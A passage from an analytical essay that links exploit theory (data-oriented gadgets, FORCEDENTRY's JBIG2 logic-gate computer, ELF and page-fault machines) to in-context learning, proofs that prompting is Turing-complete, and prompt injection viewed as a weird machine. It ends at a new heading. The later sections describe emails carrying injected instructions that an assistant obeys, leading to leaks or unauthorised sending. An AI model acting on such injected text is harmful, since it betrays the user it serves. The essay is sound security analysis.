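Hu and colleagues illustrate the method with a short piece of code modelled on a file server. It reads messages in a loop and, depending on the type of message, copies one number or adds another to a running total. The code that reads a message doesn't check its length, so each message can also overwrite the variables that determine which numbers the server uses and where it puts the results. This gives an attacker a copy instruction and an add instruction that work on almost any part of memory. The attacker can also overwrite the limit on the number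 of rounds, so the loop can go on executing these instructions for as long as messages arrive. Hu and colleagues call the instructions data-oriented gadgets and the loop a gadget dispatcher. They could make the server add the same number to every item in an unrelated linked list by sending two messages per item, one to do the addition and one to move to the next item.

A data-oriented gadget has to meet stricter conditions than one of Shacham's. It must lie on a path that the program could legitimately take, so fragments hidden inside other instructions can't be used. The program also executes many unrelated instructions between gadgets. These may overwrite the processor's registers, so gadgets have to pass their results through memory.

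Hu and colleagues used a tool to find 7,518 gadgets and 5,052 dispatchers in nine real programs, and confirmed that attackers could reach 1,273 of the gadgets through publicly known flaws. Eight of the programs contained gadgets for arbitrary computation, though the team confirmed only two as suitable for Turing-complete attacks. Combining the gadgets was harder than finding them because there were far too many possible chains to search. The team therefore built three complete exploits partly by hand, "guided by intuition". One of these interacted with its target more than 700 times.

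### A computer made of drawing commands

FORCEDENTRY, an exploit by the company NSO Group, shows how far attackers will take this approach. Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group that investigates spyware, captured it in 2021 when it was being used against a Saudi activist. It arrived through Apple's iMessage, and the victim didn't have to open or click on anything. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's security team Project Zero, analysed the sample and judged it one of the most technically sophisticated exploits they had seen.

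It relied on JBIG2, an image format from the late 1990s for black-and-white scans of documents. JBIG2 files are small because they store repeated shapes only once. If a page contains a hundred similar e's, the file keeps one of them and a list of the places where the decoder should draw it. The copies don't quite match the originals, so the file can also store corrections that mark the pixels that differ. The decoder applies a correction by combining each of its pixels with the pixel already on the page, using one of four logical operations: AND, OR, XOR or XNOR. XOR, for example, gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

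These operations are harmless within a picture, but a memory error in the decoder allowed them to act on bits outside the picture. The attackers then had to calculate memory addresses that they couldn't know in advance. In an attack on a web browser, a script in the page can do this arithmetic. JBIG2 has no scripts, and the decoder goes through a file's commands only once, in order, so NSO's developers built the arithmetic out of the correction commands.

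Beer and Groß explain why this is possible in principle. XOR with 1 turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. Doing this to the result of an AND gives an operation called NAND, and engineers can build any digital circuit from NANDs alone. In practice the simplest sums take many steps. The textbook circuit for addition works from right to left, as people do on paper. For two digits a and b and a carry c from the previous column, it computes

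sum = a XOR b XOR c

new carry = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b)).

The circuit can use the result of a XOR b twice, so each column takes five operations. Adding two 64-bit numbers takes 320 operations, whereas an ordinary processor does it in one instruction.

FORCEDENTRY contains more than 70,000 commands, which define a small computer with registers, a 64-bit adder and a comparator. The exploit uses this computer to search memory, do arithmetic and run the first operations of the attack's next stage, all while a single image stream is being decompressed. Beer and Groß describe the computer as slower than JavaScript but computationally equivalent.

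An attacker may not need such a machine even in similar circumstances. NSO's later iMessage exploit, BLASTPASS, also used a compressed image. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) reports the analyst's initial hunch that it would build a similar weird machine from features of the WebP image format, which turned out to be "completely wrong".

### Machines that need no coding error

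The logical operations used in FORCEDENTRY were part of the image format's design, and the memory error only let them act on memory outside the image buffer. Other researchers have found programmable mechanisms in systems where every part works as documented.

One weird machine is in the loader, the Linux software that puts a program into memory and prepares it to run. A program file, in a format called ELF, contains code and tables of metadata for the loader. Some entries in these tables make the loader calculate an address and write it to a particular place. *"Weird Machines" in ELF* (Shapiro, Bratus and Smith, 2013) presents a tool that translates programs from a tiny but Turing-complete programming language into such entries. The tool needs only three of the 37 entry types defined in the standard. One type copies a block of memory, and the other two add numbers and store the result. All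 the entries are well formed, and the loader carries out the computation before the program's own code starts. An attacker would already have to be able to alter the file, so this machine is mainly a way to hide a computation from defenders who inspect only the code.

Bangert, Bratus and colleagues, in *The Page-Fault Weird Machine*, computed without the processor completing a single instruction. When a program uses an address with no memory behind it, an x86 processor raises a page fault and looks in a table for the code that handles such faults. Bangert and colleagues put another invalid address in this table, so handling one fault caused another, indefinitely. The processor writes information about each fault to memory, and with carefully arranged tables, these writes act as a computer with one instruction. That instruction takes a number from one memory cell, subtracts 1, puts the result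 in another cell, and continues at one of two places depending on whether the number was already zero. The researchers used it to run the Game of Life, a simulation of cells on a grid, according to *Julian Bangert and Sergey Bratus*, a page from the Pwnie Awards, which are annual prizes for security research.

Bangert and colleagues were careful not to call their construction a vulnerability or an exploit. They also use "weird machine" more loosely than Dullien, who requires a weird state. They mean a programming model made up of the primitives a target offers and the customary ways of using them.

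*How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM*, describes the programmer's error as only one of many ways into a weird machine, and predicts that attackers will find another if somebody closes it. FORCEDENTRY partly supports this view, since the logic operations it used were part of the image format. Apple's response also went beyond fixing the memory error. In September 2021, iOS 15 moved the decoding into a more isolated process, and in October an update to iOS 14 restricted the image formats that could reach the old one. However, the ELF and page-fault machines show only that hidden computing power is common, not that an outsider can always reach it or do harm with it.

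### How much power an exploit needs

Papers about these techniques often prove that the machine is Turing-complete. Dullien objects to using this as a test of exploitability, and some of the researchers who wrote such proofs support his objection. Shapiro and colleagues say it is a mistake to think that a Turing-complete machine is more dangerous in practice than a simple one that gives the attacker full control. They regard Turing-completeness as an upper estimate of the attacker's power. Bratus and Bangert (2013), in the slides for their talk *Page Fault Liberation Army*, wished for a finer scale, better suited to exploits.

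Roemer and colleagues point out that, on most systems, a short chain of borrowed code can change the permissions on a piece of memory. Ordinary machine code can then do everything else, so the chain itself doesn't have to support general computation. Turing-completeness without injected code matters in practice only where nobody can change these permissions. Their examples are a Sequoia voting machine and the iPhone of that period.

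In individual cases, too, a machine's computational power doesn't determine how exploitable it is. Dullien's exploit steals a secret with two instructions, while the page-fault machine can in principle compute anything but violates no security property by itself. FORCEDENTRY falls between them in power. Beer and Groß call the compression format it uses Turing-complete, but the format's commands run once each in a fixed order. Strictly speaking, that makes each file a circuit of limited size, which can repeat a step only if the file contains the commands for it again. Such a circuit could still do the calculations NSO needed.

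Paykin and colleagues suggest a more useful question, taken from Bratus and Anna Shubina, which is whether attackers can build a large attack out of smaller ones that are easier to understand. Attackers want to program their attacks "easily and efficiently", and building them this way means they no longer have to craft each one by hand. By this standard, the aa4bmo primitive is valuable because other parts of an exploit can rely on it, even though it writes only four bytes.

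### What it costs to program such a machine

The first difficulty, as Dullien noted, is finding out what the instructions do and coping with how awkward they are. Each instruction's effect depends on both the program's code and the particular weird state in which the machine starts.

Shacham describes this awkwardness in return-oriented programming. A library function does a substantial piece of work and receives its data in a standard way, while a fragment of two or three instructions does very little, and its inputs and outputs are wherever the surrounding code happened to put them. Shacham compared switching from functions to fragments to giving up a high-level language for assembler. Fragments may also have unwanted side effects. In the file-server example from Hu and colleagues, each message triggers some operations that the attacker needs and others that the attacker doesn't.

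The resulting instruction set may work on only one version of the target. Shacham built his gadgets from the C library in one release of one Linux distribution. He expected other versions to contain equivalents, but an attacker would have to find them and adjust the exploit. Shapiro and colleagues tested their tool only on the compiler and libraries of Ubuntu 11.10, though they saw no reason it could not work elsewhere. Systems now load code at unpredictable addresses, so an attacker who knows every gadget in a library may still have to find the library's address. In the versions of this protection that Roemer and colleagues examined, each library moved as a single piece, so an attacker who knew one address in it could work out all the others.

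Researchers had partly automated the search for return-oriented gadgets by 2011, and Hu and colleagues' tool did the same for data-oriented ones. Finding unfamiliar kinds of weird machine is harder. Trail of Bits wrote in 2018 that no tools yet existed to identify and classify them, and it expected browsers and operating systems to be especially difficult because of their size.

Exploit writers need to do much of this work only once. Roemer and colleagues made a general-purpose language for return-oriented exploits and a compiler that translates it into gadgets, so its users don't have to handle the gadgets directly. Commercial security tools soon supported the technique too. General methods have lasted longer than individual gadgets. Heap feng shui, for example, spread from one program's allocator to all the major ones, according to *How Exploits Impact Computer Science Theory*. Attackers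 can reuse such methods because the methods depend on how a kind of software normally works, and developers rarely change that when they fix a bug.

Attackers also benefit because the instructions stay the same while they work. *Weird Machine Compositors* (2026), a paper on software that links AI models with other tools, observes that a processor's design doesn't change between the attacker's analysis and the attack, whereas the small expression languages in such software gain instructions as their developers add features. Dullien doubts that even randomness added by defenders protects a program for long against someone who attacks it repeatedly. Each new exploit is for a machine closely related to the last one, and some fragments of the earlier programs will probably still work.

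## In-context learning as an instruction set

People who use a language model can write down what they want, whereas exploit writers have to discover their instructions. Through in-context learning, the same model can translate a letter, sort a list or play by the rules of an invented game. Its generality as a machine depends on whether the text can define new operations or only select ones the model already has, and on how many operations the model can carry out in a row without a mistake.

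### One set of weights, many functions

Suppose the context window contains three pairs, "lamp → pl", "bird → db" and "stone → es", followed by "music →". A model that picks up the rule continues with "cm", the last letter of the word and then the first. If only the outputs change, so that the pairs are "lamp → 4", "bird → 4" and "stone → 5", the same model continues with "5", the number of letters in "music".

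The choice of pairs matters. "Lamp" and "bird" both have four letters, so they also fit the rule "fourth letter, then first". Only "stone" excludes that rule, because the rule would give "ns".

Millière (2023), in *The Alignment Problem in Context*, describes this kind of prompt formally. Call the list of example pairs D and the new input x. If M stands for the model, its output is M(D, x). Once somebody has chosen D, the output depends on x alone:

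f_D(x) = M(D, x).

Training determines M, while whoever writes the prompt determines D and therefore the function f_D. A description in words, such as "write the last letter and then the first", can replace the examples. The function lasts only as long as D stays in the context window. Before models like GPT-3, developers had to train a model further to get good results on a new task, so they needed a separate model for each task.

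### How the examples take effect

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks built in layers. In each layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A head scores how relevant each earlier position is to the current one, then averages the contents of those positions, weighted by the scores.

The simplest way to use earlier text is to copy it. If a text has mentioned Christopher Moretti and the name Christopher comes up again, two attention heads can together predict "Moretti". A head in one layer marks each position with the token just before it, so the position of "Moretti" is marked "Christopher". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token from that position. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage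 and colleagues (2022) found that these heads form early in training, just as models abruptly become better at using earlier text. They had strong causal evidence that the heads produce this improvement in small models, but mostly correlations in larger ones. Literal copying can't produce "cm" after "music", because "cm" appears nowhere in the prompt.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that models also form a compact internal representation of the task. They gave a model several example pairs and recorded the numbers that one of its layers produced at the final arrow. They then inserted those numbers into a second run with a new input and no examples. The model usually still performed the task, with the inserted numbers, which they call a task vector, replacing the examples.

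A transformer can also imitate a learning algorithm. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, reduces a model's error by adjusting its weights in small steps. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how a simplified attention layer can compute the prediction that one such step would give. Take the task of predicting y as w × x, where w is unknown, and start from w = 0. One step on the squared error gives

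w = η(x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_k y_k),

where η is the step size. The prediction for a new input x is therefore

η(x₁x · y₁ + x₂x · y₂ + … + x_k x · y_k).

Each term multiplies an example's answer by a score that compares the example's input with the new input, and attention computes sums of this form. With the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.2, w is 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, so the prediction for 3 is 2 × 3 = 6. Small transformers trained on such tasks behaved much like this construction. It is less clear whether large models trained on ordinary text do the same.

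### Learning functions that no one stored

It is hard to tell whether a task is new to a commercial model, because nobody can be sure what its training text contained. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) by training transformers from scratch only on made-up functions. In their basic experiment, each function multiplied 20 input numbers by separate hidden coefficients and added the results. Each training prompt used a new random set of coefficients and showed the model a series of inputs and outputs. The model had to predict each output from its input and the pairs before it.

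Garg and colleagues then tested the model on functions with fresh coefficients, scaling the error so that always answering zero would score 1. After 40 examples, its error was below 0.001. This was close to the result of least squares, the standard statistical method, which needs 20 examples to find 20 unknown coefficients exactly.

The model was trained on at most 32 million sets of coefficients. Using the nearest of these to predict the outputs for a new set would have given an error of about 0.2, so the model can't have been looking up a stored function. It had learned a method for fitting any function of this kind. Transformers trained in the same way on decision trees or small neural networks learned to fit those as well.

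Theoretical work in 2025 and 2026 has moved from simple functions to whole algorithms, and to inputs longer than those in training. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers that generalize to longer inputs can in principle carry out any computation, and tests the theory by training transformers on demanding arithmetic tasks. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a prompt that works on a sample of cases can be relied on for the rest only if the sample size exceeds the prompt's length, leaving aside some small factors. A long prompt tested on only a few inputs may therefore fail on others.

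### Locating a task or learning one

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 called language models "few-shot learners" because GPT-3 did better on many tasks after reading a few solved examples. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that the examples often don't teach the model anything. Ten pairs of sentences are too few to learn French from, so a model that translates French after reading ten must have learned the language in training. The examples only direct it to a skill it already has, which Reynolds and McDonell call task location.

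They tested this by having two smaller versions of GPT-3 translate from French to English. The table gives the larger version's BLEU scores, which measure overlap with human translations.

| Prompt | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's wording, as reproduced by Reynolds and McDonell | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 |
| Only the names of the two languages, each with a colon | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 |
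| A sentence introducing a "masterful French translator" | 32.9 | not tested | not tested |

With the colon format, ten examples barely improved the score and a single example lowered it. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the outputs that GPT-3 had processed the single example as part of a continuing story, so the example's meaning carried over into the translation.

These results support task location for translation, though less strongly than the paper suggests. On the smaller model, the colon format scored 23.5 without examples, below the 25.1 that OpenAI's wording scored with ten examples. OpenAI had also reported 38.3 for the larger model with 64 examples, and no prompt without examples came close. Translation is also a favourable case for task location, because a few examples couldn't teach a model to translate.

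Millière considers in-context learning a genuine form of learning, even though its effects don't last. The experiment by Garg and colleagues supports him, because their model fitted functions that weren't in its training data. But the model had been trained on millions of functions of the same kind, so part of the dispute is about what to call a task. If each function counts as a task, the model learned a new one, but if "fit a linear function" counts as one task, the model located that task and the examples supplied its data.

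If prompts can only locate tasks the model learned in training, a language model resembles a computer with a huge, fixed library of routines, and the word "translate" calls one of them. If the model can also learn new tasks from a prompt, whoever writes the input can define instructions that training never covered.

This difference affects the machine's generality less than one might expect. FORCEDENTRY, for instance, did all its arithmetic with a few logical operations. A model that could only locate tasks would still be a general machine if one of those tasks was looking up a rule in a list and the model could apply the rules repeatedly to its own output.

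### A transformer that runs any program

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting is Turing-complete. They constructed a single transformer, Γ, for which every function φ that a computer can compute has a finite prompt π_φ. For every input x on which φ is defined,

readout(Γ(π_φ followed by x)) = φ(x),

where "readout" picks the answer out of the text that Γ generates. The same prompt works for every input, however long.

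The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes, A and B, which are endless rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. The machine can move one cell left or right on a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on what the current cell holds, or halt. For example, the following program inverts one bit on tape A, if one ignores the special code that the proof uses for inputs:

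| Number | Instruction |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | If the cell on tape A holds 1, jump to instruction 3 |
| 1 | Write 1 on tape A |
| 2 | Halt |
| 3 | Write 0 on tape A |
| 4 | Halt |

Most instructions in the prompt are single tokens. The jump is written as a token for "if A holds 1", three plus signs for the distance, and a closing mark. Because plus signs encode the distance, a fixed alphabet of 23 tokens can express jumps of any length.

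Γ executes the program by writing a log. If the cell holds 1, the log records that the condition was true and that the machine jumped forward three places, wrote 0 and halted. The log is Γ's only record of the tapes, so Γ uses it each time to work out the machine's position and the current cell's contents. The log is an example of chain of thought, the text a model generates on the way to its answer. Qiu and colleagues point out that chain of thought is essential. Without it, such transformers can't even determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones.

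The method is fairly efficient. A computation that takes t steps on an ordinary machine with two tapes needs a log whose length is proportional to t. With more tapes, the length grows at most in proportion to t log t.

The proof assumes that all arithmetic is exact, that each attention head considers only the positions with the highest score, and that the output can be as long as the computation requires. In practice, attention heads use the softmax function, which gives every position some weight. Jiang and colleagues removed this discrepancy by proving that transformers with softmax attention are Turing-complete, given a suitable way of encoding the distance between tokens. Qiu and colleagues also chose the weights of Γ by hand, and Γ can't process English prompts. They proved that the transformer design allows universal prompting, but not that any trained model has this ability.

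### Trained models as universal computers

Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, obtained a similar result for a real model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. A model that reads at most a few thousand tokens at a time has finitely many possible inputs, so by itself it is no more powerful than a finite-state machine. Schuurmans therefore used the model as a processor and connected it to an external memory. A short program, which did little more than match simple patterns, fetched a prompt from the memory, gave it to the model and stored any values that the model's reply assigned. One of these values determined the next prompt.

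Schuurmans used this arrangement to simulate a universal Turing machine, a simple machine that can imitate any other computer if it has enough memory. This one has 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for instance, it moves right whichever symbol it reads, but goes to state B after a 0 and stays in state A after a 1. Each prompt combined the rule for one state with worked examples of "if … then" statements. There were only 29 cases to check, and the model got all of them right. Under greedy decoding, the model always chose the most probable next token, so a case that worked once would work every time.

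Writing these prompts took some effort. Schuurmans called the model's behaviour brittle and reported that some other models failed. The prompts had to be very compact, and he couldn't get reliable results from "if … then … else" statements, which made it hard to simulate a smaller universal machine that needs three conditions for each state.

*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) replaced the separate memory with a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963. A Lag system works on a string of symbols. At each step it finds the rule for the first two symbols, adds the rule's result to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. This resembles the way a language model adds tokens to a text. The researchers translated the same universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules and put them all in one prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro,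 which applied every rule correctly.

The model still depends on a loop outside it. At each step, the loop gives the model the prompt and the next two symbols, then adds the reply to the end of the string. The string serves as the computer's memory and can grow far beyond the context window. It grows because sixteen of the rules produce two symbols instead of one. Without those rules, the string would stay the same length, and the system could simulate only machines that never use more space than their input takes up.

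It is also an extremely slow computer. With a string of n symbols, moving the Turing machine one cell to the left takes 2n steps. Moving it one cell to the right normally takes n(n − 1)² + 3n steps, because symbols at the front of the string have to travel all the way round repeatedly. For a string of 100 symbols, a move to the left takes 200 calls to the model and a move to the right takes 980,400.

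Google later withdrew the version of Gemini that the researchers had used for their most recent proof, so outsiders could no longer check it. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) repeats the proof with Llama 4, whose weights are public, and a smaller set of 1,857 rules. The researchers found the prompt by automated trial and error, using the rules that Llama got wrong to improve the next attempt. With the final prompt, Llama got all 1,857 right.

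### What the proofs assume about memory and length

A universal computer needs unlimited memory in theory, but real computers are called universal even though their memory is finite. Proofs that language models are universal differ in where the unlimited memory is located and how much precision they require.

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer of fixed size and fixed precision can compute any computable function if the prompt contains a description of the right Turing machine. The context window must grow with the amount of memory the task uses. Earlier proofs had suggested that it must grow with the number of steps, which can be much larger because a long computation may reuse a small memory many times. Where precision does have to grow, it can grow very slowly. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized)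 Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the precision of the attention weights grows at most with the logarithm of the logarithm of the computation's length.

In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) consider a single transformer that is completely fixed, including its method of encoding positions, while its input grows without limit. They show that with finite precision, such a transformer can't even do arithmetic on expressions of every length, because its position codes eventually repeat and small attention weights get rounded down to zero.

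They also proved a limit that holds even with perfect precision. In a transformer with L layers, changing one token in an input of n tokens, other than the last, alters the output scores by at most

C (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C is a constant that depends on the model. As n grows, this shrinks to nothing, so the model can't keep a clear preference for the right answer when the answer depends on a single token. The limit has little practical force for a deep model, however. With 40 layers, (ln n)³⁹/n doesn't fall below 1 until the input is about 10⁹⁰ tokens long.

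Qiao and colleagues then proved that agents with a memory and simple tools are Turing-complete, even if their transformers have finite precision. The simulations on Gemini and Llama avoid long inputs in a similar way, because each call contains the same rules and only two new symbols.

### Why a suitable prompt may be hard to find

Universality guarantees that a prompt exists, but the prompt may be very long. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens must answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions according to an arbitrary answer key. There are 2^1000 possible keys but only about 2^312 prompts of 20 tokens, so hardly any of the keys can have a prompt that short. Covering every key would require some prompts of at least 65 tokens, even if the model made perfect use of every token. Yu and colleagues prove a more general limit. For certain sets of questions, no transformer with fixed weights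 can be prompted to give every possible set of answers if prompt length can grow only polynomially with the length of the answers.

A short prompt may exist and still be hard to find. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a prompt of limited length reaches a required level of accuracy is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer. You can easily check a proposed prompt by running the model, but probably no efficient method always finds one. The proof encodes a logical puzzle in a specially constructed transformer, so that finding the prompt means solving the puzzle. The result concerns the worst case, and finding a prompt for an ordinary model and an everyday task may be easy.

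Lewandowski and colleagues make the same distinction in an experiment with untrained networks. They left each network's weights at their random starting points and trained two smaller networks around it, one to encode the symbols of the Lag system and one to decode the output. With 64-dimensional symbols, this worked in each of three kinds of network for all 30 random starting points they tried. The result depends heavily on the trained encoder and decoder, which have to find symbols to which a random network happens to respond correctly. Even so, the experiment suggests that universality alone is easy to achieve.

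Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training adds programmability, which they define as the ease of finding a suitable prompt. An untrained network needs a specially learned code, while a trained one can be programmed with a description in ordinary language. This is more directly relevant to how hard a weird machine is to program than any proof of Turing-completeness, which, as Dullien objected, doesn't measure exploitability.

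Ordinary language is convenient but imprecise. Reynolds and McDonell describe a prompt that asks for a translation from French to English and then supplies a French sentence. GPT-3's most common failure was to continue with another French sentence. Adding a new line after the sentence or quotation marks around it makes a translation more likely, but neither rules out other continuations. They therefore advise writing prompts that fit the intended continuation and no others. An exploit writer has a similar problem with a primitive that has side effects.

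### How many steps a model gets right

A long procedure requires each step to be very reliable. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing n steps without an error is pⁿ. At 99.9 per cent per step, that chance falls to one half after 693 steps.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how long models can keep following a simple procedure. They gave models a table that assigned a number to each of many words, then a list of words, and asked for a running total. The content was new to the models, but each step required only a look-up and an addition. GPT-5, which reasons at length before it answers, could execute more than 1,000 steps in a single reply, while the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432. Models that answered without reasoning first made more mistakes once their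 context contained earlier ones. Much stronger models have come out since, so these figures are best read as a lower limit on what current models can do.

In a January 2026 test, Llama 4 correctly applied all 1,857 rules from the description in its prompt, though they were unfamiliar and arbitrary. Each call contains only the same rules and two symbols, so a long history can't cause errors. With greedy decoding and fixed random seeds, each rule also gives the same result every time. Errors therefore never build up, and the computation can continue as long as the loop keeps running. Someone who only adds text to another person's prompt controls neither the loop nor the settings, and has to rely on the model to keep track of the computation unaided, as in the running-total test.

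## Does a language model meet the definition?

A language model that applies rules from its prompt is a programmable machine, but people are programming it as its developers intended, just as they do with a Python interpreter. A weird machine in Dullien's sense must also have left the states its developer intended. Researchers have asked whether language models meet this definition but have not settled the question. In May 2026 the annual LangSec workshop held a panel on AI and formal methods, and its programme included the question of what might connect language-theoretic security, AI and weird machines. *Weird Machine Compositors* argues that two stages of processing in ordinary software can each work correctly and still form a weird machine together. It leaves open whether the same happens when one of the stages is a language model.

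### The five elements

Under Dullien's definition, an attack needs an intended machine, weird states, a way into them, instructions, and a security property for the attacker to break. An email summariser is a simple test case. The developer writes a one-line prompt asking for a two-sentence summary, pastes in an incoming message, and shows the user the model's reply. A stranger sends a message containing an instruction, and the model follows it.

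A language model fits the part of the definition about instructions best. Dullien listed four properties of weird machines, and a language model has all of them. It takes its instructions from input, nobody knows in advance which behaviours an input can produce, its practical computing power is uncertain, and its instruction set emerged from training rather than design. However, the model also has these properties in normal use, and treating input as instructions matters only once the machine has entered a weird state.

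A weird state is harder to find. The weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the model's state between tokens is the text so far and the numbers the model has computed from it. Any sequence of tokens that fits in the context window is a valid input, and the software that runs the model does the same kind of arithmetic on every sequence. As a program for predicting the next token, the model is in a sane state whether it summarises the stranger's message or obeys it.

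There is also no obvious step that moves the model into a weird state. In Dullien's linked-list attack, the flipped bit moves the server into a weird state, and the attacker's later inputs are the program. In the summariser, the stranger's message has to both cause the move and be the program, and the model processes it exactly as it does any other message.

A security property is easier to supply, because it concerns what the whole application does. Dullien allows such properties to be about probabilities, so they can apply to models even though models choose their words partly at random. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a study of prompt injection, defines correct behaviour by the user's task and some fixed constraints, which an injected instruction can't change. Each test attack has its own conditions for success, such as a wrong answer, a leak of private information or an unauthorised action.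 These conditions are enough to count successful attacks, but Dullien's rule for the secret-keeping server is stronger, because it sets one limit in advance for every possible strategy.

### A machine without a specification

The remaining element is the intended machine, which is needed to determine which states are weird. If the intended machine is whatever the trained weights compute, the model can never depart from it. Following a stranger's instructions is then the model's ordinary operation on text from the wrong source. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* similarly argues that the influence of data on behaviour is "a feature, not a bug", because people want a model to change how it works in response to what they tell it, and that this feature makes prompt injection possible.

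One reply is that ordinary software seldom has a full specification either. Dullien says that programmers often have to work from a "non-existent or highly incomplete specification", and his theory still applies to their programs. But the developer of the secret-keeping server could say at once what should happen when a user sends a zero, even if nobody had written it down. Nobody could say what a general-purpose model should write after every possible text, because nobody has decided it. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Durak and colleagues, 2026) tries to define AI security with formal games like Dullien's, and notes that the objectives are "often underdefined".

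Even the rule about whose instructions count is hard to write out in full. Developers commonly train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which puts the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above any in third-party content. Suppose a user asks an assistant to deal with the morning's email, which includes a request from the user's accountant for last year's tax return. The user probably wants the assistant to send it, but certainly wouldn't want it sent to a stranger who made the same request in the same words.

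*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) therefore analyses prompt injection with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. In this theory, whether it is appropriate to share information depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is, and the conditions under which it may be shared. A complete intended machine for the email assistant would have to include such norms, which vary by setting and which people sometimes revise.

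The objection holds for a general-purpose model considered on its own. But an application that uses the model may have a clear purpose, and the model's developer may have a policy on how it should behave. The table shows how the elements change with the choice of intended machine.

| Element | The model as an interpreter | The application | The developer's policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended machine | continues any text | summarises emails | behaves as the policy requires |
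| Weird state | none | the reply so far could not begin any acceptable summary | any breach of the policy |
| Way in | none needed | the model begins to obey the email | an input that training did not prepare the model for |
| Instructions | any text | text in the email | text from the user or anyone else |
| Security property | left to the application | for example, no email can cause the assistant to send another | the policy's prohibitions |

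### The model as an interpreter

If the model is an ordinary interpreter, prompt injection is related to SQL injection. CERT.at's *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an article by Austria's computer emergency response team, groups both with buffer overflows because in each case a system treats data as code. This kind of flaw is older than computer networks. The American telephone system once sent control signals down the same lines as conversations, so a caller with a whistle of the right pitch could operate it. The article also describes a chief executive who forwarded a phishing email to a secretary with the words "please handle this". The executive wanted the secretary to check the email, but the secretary followed its instructions.

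In SQL injection, the database correctly carries out a valid command. The mistake is in the application, which let a stranger write part of that command, and the summariser's developer has made the same mistake.

A database sorts each query into commands and values before running it, and an SQL injection makes the database treat some of the attacker's input as commands. A language model has no such categories, so David C prefers to call it an "inherently confusable deputy" in the National Cyber Security Centre article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged attacker tricks into using its privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can fix this fault in ordinary software, but David C argues that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and limit the damage.

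A database runs every valid command it receives, while a model often ignores injected ones because its developer trained it to follow the instruction hierarchy. This training gives the model some ability, though an unreliable one, to tell which instructions it should follow. Calling the model an interpreter accurately describes how it processes text but doesn't explain why it follows some injected instructions and ignores others.

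### The application as the intended machine

The summariser's developer is in much the same position as Dullien's developer, but starts from a general-purpose model and writes directions that make it imitate a summariser. The real machine's state is then the directions, the email and the reply so far. This state is sane if the reply so far could begin an acceptable summary. Once the model writes something no summary would contain, the state matches no state of the intended machine. The model then continues with the same operation it uses to continue a summary, as a weird machine does in Dullien's definition.

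The timing differs slightly. Dullien's attacker puts the machine into a weird state and then sends the program, whereas the summariser's model has the whole email in its context window before it begins to reply. The model uses the email again to predict each new token, so the email works like a program the attacker stored in advance.

The model also gives the application far more computing power than it needs. A summariser never has to apply nearly two thousand arbitrary rules, as Llama 4 did, but an attacker may be able to use that ability. CERT.at's article describes an earlier case of excess power in the Java logging library Log4j. An application needs such a library only to record events, but Log4j also replaced certain variables in the text it recorded. One kind of replacement let attackers run their own code on a server by getting it to log their text. A logging library can work without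 this feature, but the summariser needs its model's ability to follow instructions because the developer's own directions depend on it.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an acceptable summary. If an email says that a meeting has moved to Friday, a good summary repeats this, whether or not it is true. If the sender asks for the summary to call the email urgent, a good summary could say "the sender calls this urgent", but "this is urgent" may mean the model has obeyed the request. Some states will therefore be neither clearly sane nor clearly weird.

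The definition from Paykin and colleagues, which compares a running program with its source, avoids part of this difficulty. In the source, the summariser is a function that takes an email and returns text. No code that calls this function could make it send an email. If the developer has connected the model to a mail tool and a stranger's message causes the model to send an email, the message is an exploit, however one defines a good summary. A misleading summary is still hard to classify, because the function returns text either way.

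The intended machine also becomes less useful as the application becomes more general. A summariser that forwards an email has clearly left its intended states. But a general-purpose agent may send emails, delete files and visit websites because its user asked it to. Its intended machine includes all these actions, and an action is wrong only if nobody with the authority to request it has done so. The intended machine must therefore keep track of who asked for what, and whether the agent enters a weird state depends on whether the model keeps track too.

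### Who the model takes to be speaking

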